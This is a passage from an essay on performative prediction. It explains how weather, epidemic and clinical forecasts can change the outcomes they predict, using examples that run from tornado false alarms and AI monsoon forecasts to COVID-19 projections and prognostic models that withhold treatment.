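The usual explanation is that viewers are more forgiving when they carry an umbrella needlessly than when they get soaked. If so, the forecasters had a steering disposition, since they chose the number for its effect on people, even though it had no effect on the rain. Accuracy can't have been the motive, because under the quadratic score, reporting 0.2 when the true chance is 0.055 lowers the average score by 0.042, and forecasters can't make up the loss by making it rain. Something other than the score, such as higher ratings or fewer complaints, would have to reward the exaggeration.

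But the motive is less certain than the bias. Bickel and Kim suggest the bias may have come from the channel's editing tools. Its forecasters set the probability indirectly. They changed a description, say from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and software adjusted the numbers to match.

The average bias was also much smaller a few years later. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, examined almost 13 million forecasts from November 2008 to October 2010. In the warmer half of the year, The Weather Channel's next-day forecasts averaged a 22.5% chance of rain, and it rained 21.8% of the time. In the colder half, they averaged 24.8%, against an actual frequency of 21.6%. For three to seven days ahead, the channel's forecasts gave too low a chance of rain on average. So did the National Weather Service's, but this is partly because the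 service usually left chances of 10% or less blank, and Bickel and colleagues counted blanks as zero.

### Tornado warnings and false alarms

Under the cost-loss model, tornado warnings are justified even when a tornado is unlikely, so many of them will be false alarms. Sheltering in a basement takes half an hour, while staying upstairs can be fatal, so C/L is tiny. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. But people may stop heeding the warnings, in which case a false alarm today increases the harm from a later tornado.

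Research conflicts on whether false alarms make people less likely to respond to later warnings. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) estimated that tornadoes caused 12 to 29% more deaths and 14 to 32% more injuries in areas where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor and colleagues (2015) likewise found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves, although their impressions of how often local warnings were false did not match the actual records.

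*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such effect in four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. A county's actual share of false alarms did not predict whether people took shelter, and those who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to do so.

Casualty records measure the outcome that matters, but tornadoes may be deadlier in areas with many false alarms for other reasons. Surveys test more directly whether false alarms lead people to ignore warnings, but they rely on what people say they do. Raising the warning threshold to protect public trust would certainly leave more tornadoes without a warning, and it might not protect that trust.

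### AI forecasts for 38 million farmers

AI has made good weather forecasts available to many more people. Conventional forecasting needs a supercomputer to run a physics model dozens of times. *The rains are coming* (Marcou, 2026) reports that most AI models, once trained, can run on a laptop. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry used two AI models to send weekly forecasts of the start of the monsoon to 38 million farmers in 13 states.

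Farmers need to know when the lasting rains will start. The plant physiologist Arun Shanker explains in *India's AI monsoon predictions inspire investment* that farmers who sow after an early wet spell face dead seedlings, the cost of sowing again and a shorter season if a dry spell follows. The forecasts therefore predicted the start of the first substantial wet spell with no ten-day dry spell in the following month.

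Aitken and colleagues, who built the system, required its forecasts to be better than what a farmer already knows. This is harder than it sounds, because a farmer also knows whether the monsoon has started yet. In one region, historical dates alone give a 9% chance that it will start in the week after 26 June. If it hasn't started by 26 June, the farmer can rule out all the earlier dates, which raises the chance to 42%. Beyond one week ahead, the AI models on their own failed this test, and the raw forecasts from one of them, Google's NeuralGCM, were overconfident.

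Aitken and colleagues therefore combined NeuralGCM and ECMWF's AIFS with a statistical model based on 124 years of rain-gauge records. In tests on 2000 to 2024, the combination's error one week ahead, measured by the Brier score, was about 15% lower than the well-informed farmer's. The advantage shrank at longer lead times but lasted out to four weeks.

The 2025 season was a good test because it was unusual. The monsoon reached the mainland on 24 May, eight days early, and then stalled for more than two weeks. The combined model predicted the pause. But in seven of the 28 areas that received forecasts, the first message came too late to help because the lasting rains had already started.

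It is less clear how much the farmers gained. In the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*, the economist Michael Kremer, who co-directs the initiative behind the forecasts, estimated the return at more than $100 for each dollar the government spent. This estimate came before the planned surveys of how farmers had used the messages.

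The best experimental evidence comes from an earlier trial with a different forecast. Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2024), in *The value of forecasts*, randomly divided 250 villages in the state of Telangana into three groups. One received a monsoon forecast about 40 days ahead, one was offered insurance, and one got neither. J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers' in India* reports that farmers planted 22% less land when they learned that the rains would come later than they had expected, and 21% more when they learned that the rains would come earlier. Food consumption per person rose by 7% across the forecast villages.

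Farmers in the first group also earned about $341 less from their crops than similar farmers without a forecast, although the estimate is imprecise and floods disrupted the season. The forecast did not necessarily harm them, since some appear to have put more work into other businesses. Aitken and colleagues show that we cannot tell from a single season's profits whether a forecast was worth having, because a cautious farmer may sensibly give up some expected profit to avoid a disaster. They recommend checking whether farmers change their decisions. In a trial in Maharashtra, text messages with weather and market information had no effect, according to the Innovation Commission (2025).

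The Telangana forecast was also extremely accurate in the year of the trial, so the trial could not measure what happens to farmers who trust it in a year when it is wrong. Tests on the past fifty years suggest that it is right about 73% of the time.

India's weather office launched its own AI monsoon model in May 2026 (Mukherjee, 2026, *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*). That month the office also forecast that the monsoon would reach Kerala, where the season begins, by 26 May (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026, *When the rains miss 'Ashar'*). The rains came about five days after the forecast's four-day margin of error ended, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Monsoon* (2026). The Kerala date is separate from the local forecasts sent to farmers, and in past years it has correlated little with when the rains reach the rest of the country.

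### Where feedback returns

A monsoon forecast doesn't change the rain, but in Telangana it changed how much land farmers planted. Anyone forecasting the harvest there would have to consider what the farmers had been told about the monsoon.

The same effect appears in American data. On a very hot day, a forecast one degree hotter for the same actual temperature led people to spend 40 minutes less on leisure and more time on housework and paid work. Shrader and colleagues found that it also raised households' electricity use by 0.14%. A power company predicting tomorrow's demand therefore needs to know the temperature forecast as well as the temperature. If the company publishes its own forecast of a shortage and customers switch off their air conditioners, demand depends on the company's forecast, so its response function is no longer flat.

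Forecasts of deaths are similar. Extreme heat kills fewer people when they expect it, so past records of temperature and deaths reflect how good the weather forecasts were at the time. A health department that bases its predictions on those records will predict too many deaths once weather forecasts improve. If the department announces that forty people will die in tomorrow's heat, the announcement may also make the prediction wrong by prompting neighbours to check on one another.

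A hurricane bulletin can include both a forecast that affects what it predicts and one that doesn't. The storm's path doesn't depend on what forecasters publish, but traffic on the evacuation route does, because drivers who expect a jam may leave earlier or take another road. A forecaster can get the path right by studying the atmosphere alone, but predicting the traffic also requires predicting how people will respond to the bulletin. Epidemic forecasters have the same problem when they predict infections, because people may change their behavior in response to the forecast.

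## What happens when people respond to an epidemic forecast?

The simplest way to forecast an epidemic is the SIR model. It divides the population into people who can still catch the disease (S), people who have it (I) and people who have recovered or died (R). If each letter stands for a share of the population, then

dS/dt = −αSI

dI/dt = αSI − βI

dR/dt = βI

New infections occur at the rate αSI because each one requires a meeting between someone who has the disease and someone who can catch it. The contact rate α reflects how often people meet and how easily the disease passes between them, and β is the rate at which people recover or die. Infections rise as long as αS is greater than β, and they peak once S has fallen to β/α. If almost everyone could catch the disease at the start, the share of the population that has it at the peak is

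1 − β/α − (β/α) ln(α/β)

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.1. Each early case then infects ten other people, and 67% of the population has the disease at the peak. This disease is far more contagious than COVID-19 seemed in early 2020. *The coronavirus response* (Pawson, 2020) reports that Imperial College's modellers assumed each early case would infect 2.4 others.

The formula holds only if α stays constant. But a forecast that two-thirds of the country will be ill at once would scare many people into staying at home, which would lower α and make the forecast wrong.

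### A simulated public that follows the forecast

Record and Pershing added this reaction to the SIR model, using the values of α and β above. At each moment the forecaster calculates the peak from the current contact rate and announces it. People then move towards a target contact rate K = 1 − 0.8P², where P is the announced peak. They do so at a speed set by a parameter r:

dα/dt = rα(1 − α/K)

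As the contact rate falls, the forecaster announces a lower peak, and people relax a little. A forecast of 67% gives a target contact rate of 0.64. If people cut their contacts that far, the forecast would drop to 55% and the target would rise to 0.75. The contact rate settles in between, at 0.72, where the forecast is 59%. If people respond quickly, the actual peak is also 59%, so the forecast is a fixed point. This peak is about 12% lower than the 67% peak expected if nobody reacted.

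Record and Pershing also simulated people who respond to the current number of infections and ignore the forecast. The peak falls by only about 8%, because these people react too late. Even when 30% of the population has the disease, the responders' target contact rate falls only to 0.93.

The size of the peak also depends on how quickly people respond. When r is 0.1, they take about ten time units to change their behavior, which is as long as an average infection lasts in this model. At that speed or slower, responding to current infections has no noticeable effect on the peak. Responding to the forecast at the same speed still achieves most of the possible reduction, because people start earlier.

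The simulations also covered forecasters who understate or exaggerate the peak by up to 60%. For people who respond at once, the equations give these results:

| Forecast | Announced peak | Actual peak | Change from no reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% too low | 26% | 66% | −2% |
| Accurate | 59% | 59% | −12% |
| 60% too high | 78% | 49% | −27% |

The forecast that is 60% too high is as inaccurate as the one that is 60% too low, but it leads to the lowest peak of the three. Epidemic forecasters therefore face the same temptation to exaggerate as weather forecasters do on very hot days.

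These results all follow from a rule that Record and Pershing assumed, in which people cut their contacts more when the announced number is higher. Under this rule a forecast can only help, and a higher one helps more. To support the rule, they compared countries and found that governments tended to impose stricter measures when infections were higher. That is evidence of how governments react to infections, but only weak evidence of how the public reacts to forecasts. The model also leaves out any harm from staying at home, and its people have no memory. They never notice that a forecast of 78% preceded a peak of 49%, so they never start to discount the next one. The 8% and 12% therefore illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates for any real epidemic. Record and Pershing found the same overall pattern with other parameters, though the sizes of the effects changed.

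### Imperial College's Report 9

On 16 March 2020, Imperial College published Report 9, which projected mass deaths from COVID-19. Its most extreme figure for the United Kingdom was 500,000 deaths if nobody did anything. Neil Ferguson, who led the team, admitted that this was "never really going to happen", according to White in *How models change the world*.

van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021), in *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic*, trace three routes by which the report may have changed the epidemic: scientific advice, government policy and the behavior of individuals.

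The advice came from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), and it became much more definite during March. At first SAGE listed measures that might serve various goals and left the choice of goal to ministers. By 9 March it recommended some combination of measures to slow the epidemic, and on 18 March it recommended that schools close immediately. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, whose account van Basshuysen and colleagues follow, points out that SAGE had first discussed the Imperial paper on 16 March. The paper included a graph in which demand for critical-care beds rose far above supply, even with some measures in place, and some members may not have realised until then how large the gap was.

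van Basshuysen and colleagues call this route well documented, which is a little generous. There is good evidence that the advice changed and when, but they themselves say only that the model may have been the reason.

The evidence on policy is better. The government abandoned its previous strategy immediately after the report came out and adopted almost all of the recommended measures within days. Record and Pershing note that signs of the epidemic were widespread by then, so the government might have done much the same a little later without the report.

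The effect of forecasts on individuals is speculative, as van Basshuysen and colleagues acknowledge. People in many places reduced their contacts before any government told them to, and Pawson notes that school attendance fell significantly before schools closed. But people had plenty of reasons to worry besides a model's forecast.

Critics later treated the gap between projected and actual deaths as a failure of the model, which is a common mistake with projections. Van Basshuysen and colleagues reply that Report 9 contained a set of projections for different policies, and that it helped determine which projection came closest to what happened. They compare the modellers to a doctor who tells a patient that he will probably die of a heart attack within ten years if he keeps smoking and drinking. If the patient changes his habits and lives, nobody concludes that the doctor was incompetent.

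A fair test would use the projection for the policies the government actually chose. But feedback can affect even that projection, because the policy does not fully determine what people do. For much of the pandemic, Germany allowed a household to meet one additional person. Someone could obey this rule by seeing a different friend every evening or the same friend every time, and the virus spreads much more easily if the friends are different. A person who had just seen the graph of hospital beds might well choose to keep seeing the same friend.

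Report 9 used fixed numbers for such choices. In the scenario where people over 70 kept their distance, for instance, Pawson reports that the modellers assumed 75% compliance, with contacts at work down by half and contacts at home up by a quarter. If the report frightened people into complying more, the projection would be too pessimistic even if the government adopted the policy being modelled. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that a conditional forecast avoids this feedback if publishing it affects the outcome only through the reaction it is conditional on. Report 9's projections were conditional on what the government did, but not on what individuals did on their own initiative.

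Modellers can also lose credibility when they correctly warn of a disaster that is then avoided. In autumn 2020, SAGE urged the government to impose a short "circuit-breaker" lockdown, and the government refused. Van Basshuysen and colleagues think the controversy over Report 9 may have been one of the reasons. They also worry that some people took the gap between the worst case and the actual deaths as a sign that the disease had never been serious. Both suggestions are plausible, but they offer little evidence for either. The situation resembles a false tornado alarm, except that here people may have prevented the disaster by heeding the warning.

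### The Ebola projections of 2014

The same thing had happened on a smaller scale six years earlier. In September 2014, *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, written by Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues for the CDC, projected about 8,000 cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by the end of that month. The CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2014) gave a projection of about 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after correcting for unreported cases, if the epidemic continued "without additional interventions or changes in community behavior".

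In the end, all of West Africa reported fewer than 30,000 cases.

Going from 8,000 cases to 550,000 in 112 days means doubling about every 18 days. Small changes in behavior make a large difference to such a calculation. If cases had doubled every 30 days instead, there would have been about 106,000 by 20 January. Another team modeled such changes at the time. *Ebola cases and health system demand in Liberia* allowed the rates of hospital treatment, infection among health workers and safe burial to vary during the epidemic, and contrasted this with Meltzer and colleagues' approach.

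The CDC had stated its condition clearly, and it also published a best case in which the epidemic would have "almost ended" by the same date. Its director, Thomas Frieden, was optimistic that the worst case would not happen. International Business Times' *Ebola Virus Outbreak 2014* (2014) reported all this, but ran under a headline that the CDC had "predicted" 1.4 million cases. A reader who saw only the headline would have mistaken a projection for a forecast.

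Publishing the projection explains at most part of the gap between 550,000 and the actual figure. Some of the response would have happened anyway, and the assumed growth rate may have been too high. Case counts alone are not enough to work out how much of the gap is due to publication. The same problem applies to the deaths that did not occur after Report 9.

### Building behavior into the forecast

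Forecasters who ignore people's reactions should tend to predict too many infections, and some did. In *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models*, Friedman, Liu and colleagues (2021) screened 386 models and compared the seven that met their criteria, such as covering at least five countries and keeping an archive of past forecasts. For forecasts made in October 2020, the median error in total deaths after six weeks was 7 to 13%, depending on the model. After twelve weeks, it was about 27% across the models.

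The models that substantially overestimated transmission included one from Imperial College and many that did not meet the criteria. Friedman and colleagues' explanation, which they did not test, is that infections can double quickly in theory but rarely keep doing so in practice, probably because individuals and governments react. Many of the seven models had no such bias, and three of them underestimated deaths at six weeks by about 10% in October.

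The comparison also treated some projections as forecasts. The Imperial model's baseline assumed that people's movements and government measures would stay as they were, and Friedman and colleagues scored it against what happened after both had changed. (They also belong to the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, whose own model was one of the seven and did well.)

Most COVID-19 models left out human behavior. Jalali and colleagues, in *Review of human behavior integration in COVID-19 modeling studies*, examined 276 studies of measures against the disease and found that only 38% included behavior, often through a single factor such as compliance. *A scoping review of COVID-19 modelling studies in Belgium 2020-2024* covered 105 models and found that about half included it. Jo, Sharbayta and Buonomo (2026), in *Behavioral change models for infectious disease transmission*, still describe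 the field's efforts to model behavior as inconsistent and theoretically fragmented.

Several teams did better in 2026, at least on past epidemics. In *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model*, Hong, Das and colleagues (2026) extended the SIR model with a stage for people who are infected but not yet infectious. They also let the share of people who keep their distance rise and fall with the rewards for doing so, which depend on how common the disease is. They estimated those rewards from 120 days of hospital data, then forecast the following months of 2020.

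Including behavior in the model lowered its typical error in Texas, Arizona and California by 34 to 56% over 60 days and by 31 to 50% over 90 days. Without behavior, the model predicted that infections in those states would die away, and it missed the next wave. Including behavior brought no clear improvement in Colorado, because the seasons alone were enough to produce another wave.

Mao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models*, used language models to simulate the French public. They gave the models contact diaries that people had kept before the pandemic, along with the current restrictions and the state of the epidemic, and asked which contacts each person would keep. For the first lockdown, the answers implied 3.2 to 3.7 contacts a day, down from 12.7, while an estimate based on people's movements was 3.4.

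They then produced forecasts for autumn 2020, feeding each week's projected hospital admissions back to the simulated public before calculating the next week. For forecasts two to four weeks ahead, the error score was 46 to 54% lower than that of a version based on movement data. This comparison somewhat favours the language models, because the movement-based version had to assume that contacts would stay at their latest level. One week ahead, the new method only matched the best statistical forecast. The language models might also have learned the course of the French epidemic from their training data. To prevent this, Mao and colleagues hid the dates and the name of the disease. Revealing them made little difference to the results, but the researchers accept that only a test on a new epidemic could resolve the question.

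The largest errors came in forecasts made in October, shortly before France's second national lockdown. The simulated people kept meeting under the old rules because the model had no information about the new ones. *SL-BiLEM* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in a simulated epidemic with a sudden strict lockdown unlike anything in the training data. Its model multiplies the basic transmission rate by separate factors for policy, media coverage and compliance. When the lockdown came, the model's error rose by 53%, while an ordinary neural network's error rose by 1,142%. But the model received the strictness of the policy as an input, and a real forecaster would have to guess when the government was going to act. The forecast may also affect that decision, since the best-documented influence of published forecasts is on government policy.

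### The forecast or the epidemic?

None of these models includes a response to the forecast itself. The simulated people in Hong and colleagues' model respond to how many others have the disease. Those in Mao and colleagues' model see projected hospital admissions, but these stand in for the admissions that real people would have observed by that week. A widely reported forecast could affect the media factor in Wang and colleagues' model, but its effect would be impossible to separate from that of other news.

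A forecaster needs to know whether people are reacting to the epidemic or to the forecast. Suppose people halve their contacts whenever the hospitals fill up, whether or not anyone has published a forecast. A forecaster who forgets this will predict too many infections, but publishing the forecast doesn't change how many occur. The response function is flat, as it is for rain, and the forecaster only has to model people's behavior better. If people halve their contacts because of the forecast, the forecaster also has to find a fixed point. Only this second case is feedback. The overestimates that Friedman and colleagues describe are not evidence of it, because models that left out people's reactions to the epidemic would have produced them even if nobody had read a forecast.

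It is hard to tell from records of past epidemics whether people were responding to the forecast or to the epidemic itself. Forecasters calculate their forecasts from the number of cases, so frightening forecasts usually appear when case counts are frightening too. van Basshuysen and colleagues add that it is often unclear whether what people heard about the epidemic came from a model. Even the response to the epidemic alone is hard to determine from such data. Hong and colleagues estimated rewards for Texas that implied a different pattern of behavior for each of the three training periods they tried, and they cite earlier work in which different accounts of behavior fitted the same data about equally well.

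For temperature forecasts, Shrader and colleagues got around a similar difficulty by comparing days with the same weather but different forecast errors. This method doesn't carry over directly to epidemics, because people's reactions to a forecast can change the number of infections but not the temperature. An epidemic forecast may therefore miss precisely because people believed it. Researchers would have to compare places that had the same number of infections when the forecasts came out but received different forecasts, perhaps because their forecasters used different models. They could also show a forecast to randomly chosen people and track how many others they meet afterwards. That would help show how individuals change their behavior, the most speculative of the three routes, but it would reveal little about how a government responds to a report like Imperial College's.

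## Can an accurate forecast harm the people it is about?

Hospitals often write their response to a prediction into their rules, which makes the feedback easier to follow than in an epidemic, where nobody knows in advance how the public will react to a forecast. Under such rules, doctors may prescribe a drug when the predicted risk of a heart attack passes some threshold, or keep scarce ventilators for patients with a good chance of survival. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model used this way can harm patients and still be at least as good as before at identifying who will do well.

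The main example is hypothetical but medically realistic. A cancer centre gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients. Because the treatment has side effects, the centre decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest, and trains a model on past patients to predict who will survive six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours died sooner in the past, so the model gives such patients a low chance of survival and the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the centre has withdrawn the treatment from the patients it helped most. These patients now die even sooner, which makes the model's predictions look more accurate.

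Doctors already use some scores this way. For example, the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer helps doctors avoid treatment they expect to be futile in patients with a poor outlook.

### Thirty more deaths and a better score

In a hypothetical example, a hospital treats 100 patients in group A and 100 in group B. The survival rate is 40% in group A and 70% in group B. A model trained on these records predicts both rates correctly. The hospital then decides to treat only patients whose predicted survival is above 50%. Group A loses its treatment, and its survival rate falls to 10%.

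Hospitals usually judge such a model by its discrimination, meaning how well it ranks patients who have the outcome above those who don't. The standard measure is the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen survivor a higher probability of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

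| | Survivors in A | Survivors in B | AUC | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital treats everyone | 40 | 70 | 0.65 | 0.225 |
| Hospital treats only B | 10 | 70 | 0.81 | 0.195 |
| Hospital treats only B and retrains the model | 10 | 70 | 0.81 | 0.150 |

In the 2023 preprint of their paper, van Amsterdam and colleagues give a shortcut for calculating the AUC with two groups. The AUC is the average of the share of survivors who come from the group forecast to do better and the share of deaths that come from the other group. Before the change, these shares are 70/110 and 60/90, which average 0.65. Afterwards, they are 70/80 and 90/120, which average 0.81.

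Thirty more people die, yet the model scores better on both measures. Its squared error falls because outcomes are easier to predict in a group where nearly everyone dies than in one where 40% survive. Nobody rewarded the model for this, so the case involves feedback but no steering incentive.

A calibration check would reveal that something had changed, since the model predicts 40% survival for group A and only 10% survive. But the developer might respond by retraining the model on the new records. The retrained model would be calibrated and performatively stable, because it would predict 10% survival, the hospital would keep withholding treatment, and 10% would survive.

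*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) uses a hypothetical case to show how an accurate forecast might harm patients. A hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, so the hospital refuses them ECMO. They die, and the retrained model lowers the figure to 0%. If ECMO improved enough to save such patients, the hospital would not find out, because none of them would receive it.

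### When harm and good discrimination go together

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their result for a simple setting with two groups of patients. The hospital has so far treated either everyone or no one. It trains a model on those patients, then treats only people whose predicted probability is above a threshold, which in practice means only one of the groups. The mix of patients stays the same.

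They call a model *harmful* if either group does worse after deployment than before, and *self-fulfilling* if its AUC is at least as high after deployment as before. This sense of "self-fulfilling" is unusual because it concerns how the model ranks patients, not whether its predicted probabilities come true. The forecast of 40% for group A did not come true, but group A ended up further behind group B.

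The new rule changes the treatment of only one group, so the AUC rises if the gap between the groups widens and falls if it narrows. For a treatment that helps everyone, there are four cases:

| Before | The new rule treats | What changes | AUC | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | only those with good prospects | the worse-off group loses treatment | rises | harmful |
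| No one treated | only those with good prospects | the better-off group gains treatment | rises | beneficial |
| Everyone treated | only those at high risk | the better-off group loses treatment | falls | harmful |
| No one treated | only those at high risk | the worse-off group gains treatment | falls | beneficial |

To tell whether patients benefited, one therefore has to know whom the hospital treated before and whom it treats now, as well as the change in AUC. The model's accuracy on past patients doesn't help, because the proof doesn't depend on it.

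In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1, without assuming extreme treatment effects. They acknowledge that their setting is simpler than most hospitals, where doctors already treat some patients and not others, and models use many features. Their definition of harm also counts only the outcome the model predicts. For example, a patient might prefer to go without radiotherapy that gave them two more weeks of life but made them miserable.

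### A model that stays calibrated

Requiring calibration both before and after deployment is a poor way to avoid the problem, at least for models that guide treatment decisions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a model that passes this test is "not a useful OPM" (outcome prediction model).

The argument is short. With two groups and two different predictions, calibration before deployment means that each prediction equals the group's survival at that time. Calibration afterwards means that it equals the group's survival then. So survival hasn't changed in either group. But for each group,

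change in survival = change in treatment × effect of treatment

where the change in treatment is 1 if the group gains it, −1 if the group loses it and 0 otherwise. The product is zero only if the hospital treats the group as before or if the treatment makes no difference to survival.

"Not useful" is too strong when the treatment makes no difference to survival. A centre that wants to reduce overtreatment hopes to find the patients for whom radiotherapy does nothing. If it finds them and stops treating them, survival stays the same, the model stays calibrated, and the patients are spared the side effects. The proof also assumes there are only two groups. If several kinds of patient share one prediction, a change in treatment could help some and harm others in equal numbers, and the model would remain calibrated.

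### Warnings that prevent what they predict

An accurate warning can make a model seem inaccurate when people act on it. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors who see a high risk give fluids and hydrocortisone at once, which may prevent the drop in blood pressure. If the model gives 100 patients a 60% risk each and early treatment halves it, only 30 of them develop low blood pressure, so the model seems to have predicted twice the actual risk.

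A hospital that believed this might abandon the model or retrain it. If it retrained the model and set the alarm to sound only for risks above 50%, these patients' predicted risk would drop to 30% and the alarm would no longer sound for them. Doctors would stop treating them early, and their risk would go back to 60%. The hospital would be in the same position as the city that alternates between hosepipe bans and water shortages.

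Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated a model whose true performance stayed constant to measure how much worse it could appear when doctors acted on its alarms. When the alarms raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, the apparent share of alarms that were correct was about 65% too low, and the apparent share of adverse events that the model caught was about 40% too low.

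A forecast can become inaccurate because acting on it causes harm. Researchers in Pittsburgh developed a model to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients could safely stay at home, and it predicted a low risk of death for patients with asthma. Those patients had done well because doctors had sent them straight to intensive care. If doctors had relied on the model and sent them home, more of them would probably have died than it predicted. In *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, Zezulka and Genin (2025) consider this kind of error less insidious than a self-fulfilling forecast of high risk, because unexpected deaths would at least alert someone, while a death that was forecast gives no one a reason to investigate.

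### Prognosis after cardiac arrest

Intensive care doctors have long faced this difficulty, mostly without computer models. Many people remain in a coma after resuscitation from cardiac arrest. Doctors use reflexes, brain waves and blood tests to estimate the damage to the brain. If the outlook is poor, they and the family may decide to withdraw life support, and the patient dies.

Mertens, King and colleagues (2021) point out in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* that when doctors withdraw treatment because of a poor prognosis, the patient's death fits the prognosis whether or not the patient could have recovered. Doctors who are too optimistic continue treatment and see their mistake when the patient fails to wake, but doctors who are too pessimistic never find out. The paper calls a prognosis *transformative* if the patient would otherwise have recovered, and *operative* if it changed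 only how the patient came to a poor outcome. The hospital's records don't show which of the two a prognosis was.

An older test's mistakes can also make a new test look more accurate than it is. Suppose researchers try out a new brain scan and keep its results from the doctors, who still withdraw life support when an older test predicts that a patient will not recover. If both tests make this prediction about a patient who could have recovered, the patient dies after life support is withdrawn, and the new scan's prediction is recorded as correct.

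*Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,431 comatose patients who died at one American centre, to estimate how many might have recovered. In most cases doctors had withdrawn life support because of the expected brain damage. The others died of organ failure or another arrest, and decisions to limit treatment may have contributed. Three or four experts studied each case and independently estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued.

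| Chance of recovery | At least one expert thought it this high | All experts thought it this high |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 64% of patients | 16% |
| 5% or more | 31% | 5% |
| 10% or more | 14% | 1% |

The threshold behind the 64% is only a 1% chance, and the median estimate was below it. These estimates might be too low, since the experts knew that the patients had died and had learned from the same one-sided feedback. However, Elmer and colleagues also included 30 survivors without revealing their outcomes, and the experts rated every one of them above 25%. The records alone are almost no help, since counting all 1,431 patients as possible recoveries would raise the share of good outcomes at the centre from 26% to 86%.

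Studies of patients whose treatment continued are more informative. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) followed 101 patients in eight German hospitals who were still comatose after three days and whose life support continued for at least four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome. A single warning sign sometimes wrongly predicted a poor outcome. Among the 29 tested patients who later had a good outcome, five had neither pupil nor corneal reflexes in the first week. But no patient with two or more warning signs within two weeks had a good outcome.

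That is reassuring, but the numbers are small. Even if all 33 patients had taken every test, a false alarm rate of 9% would still produce no false alarms about one time in twenty. Goetze and colleagues also had to leave out 39 patients whose life support ended early, although their test results looked at least as bad as those of the patients who did poorly. *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* similarly reports that no patient whom doctors kept alive despite poor findings made an unexpected late recovery.

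So doctors are probably right about most patients with several bad signs. Patients with mixed signs are the greater worry. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* reports that, in German hospital records, doctors limited treatment early for about a third of patients with an indeterminate prognosis. Some families may have had good reasons for this, such as the patient's known wishes, but a hospital can't learn from these deaths which patients would have woken.

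Waiting longer would help, and *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Comatose Adult Survivors of Cardiac Arrest* recommends a longer period of observation for such patients if it fits what they would have wanted. Most of those who recover well wake within two weeks, but it can take three months or more to be certain of the outcome, and patients often spend that time with a breathing tube through the neck and a feeding tube into the stomach. The protocol of a current trial, *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, reduces the risk in another way. An outside doctor who doesn't know which treatment the patient received makes the prognosis at least 72 hours after the patient enters the trial. The doctor gives no advice on whether to withdraw life support.

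### What is known about models in use

There is much less evidence about computer models that hospitals use. Van Amsterdam and colleagues used proofs and simulated data, Balcarcel and colleagues described hypothetical cases, and Ansari and colleagues used simulation. Their work shows that the feedback can occur and would be hard to notice, but not how often it occurs.

One reason is that researchers often don't measure what happens to patients. *Clinical Implementation of Predictive Models Embedded within Electronic Health Record Systems*, a systematic review, covered 44 studies of models in clinical use. Half found that patients did better, ten found no improvement, and twelve didn't evaluate patient outcomes, often reporting how well the model predicted instead. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, the American and European medicines agencies recommend monitoring models after deployment,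 but also mainly for predictive performance.

The conditions for harm exist in the use of QRISK3, a model that British doctors use to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease and decide whether to prescribe statins. In *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025) note that the model's developers ignored statins that patients started during the follow-up. A patient's predicted risk may therefore be low partly because similar patients later took statins, and a doctor who sees the low number may decide not to prescribe them.

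The same can happen outside medicine. In Swiss employment records that Zezulka and Genin had analysed earlier, workers at high risk of long-term unemployment were less likely to get places on the most effective training programmes, although they stood to benefit most. A model trained on these records would correctly predict poor prospects for these workers. If an employment office then reserved its training places for people with better prospects, it would help keep that prediction correct.

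### Predicting the outcome under each treatment

The hospital in the invented example asked the wrong question. It asked who was likely to survive, when it needed to know whom the treatment would help. Suppose that group B would survive at 65% without treatment:

| | Survival with treatment | Survival without | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| Group B | 70% | 65% | 5 points |

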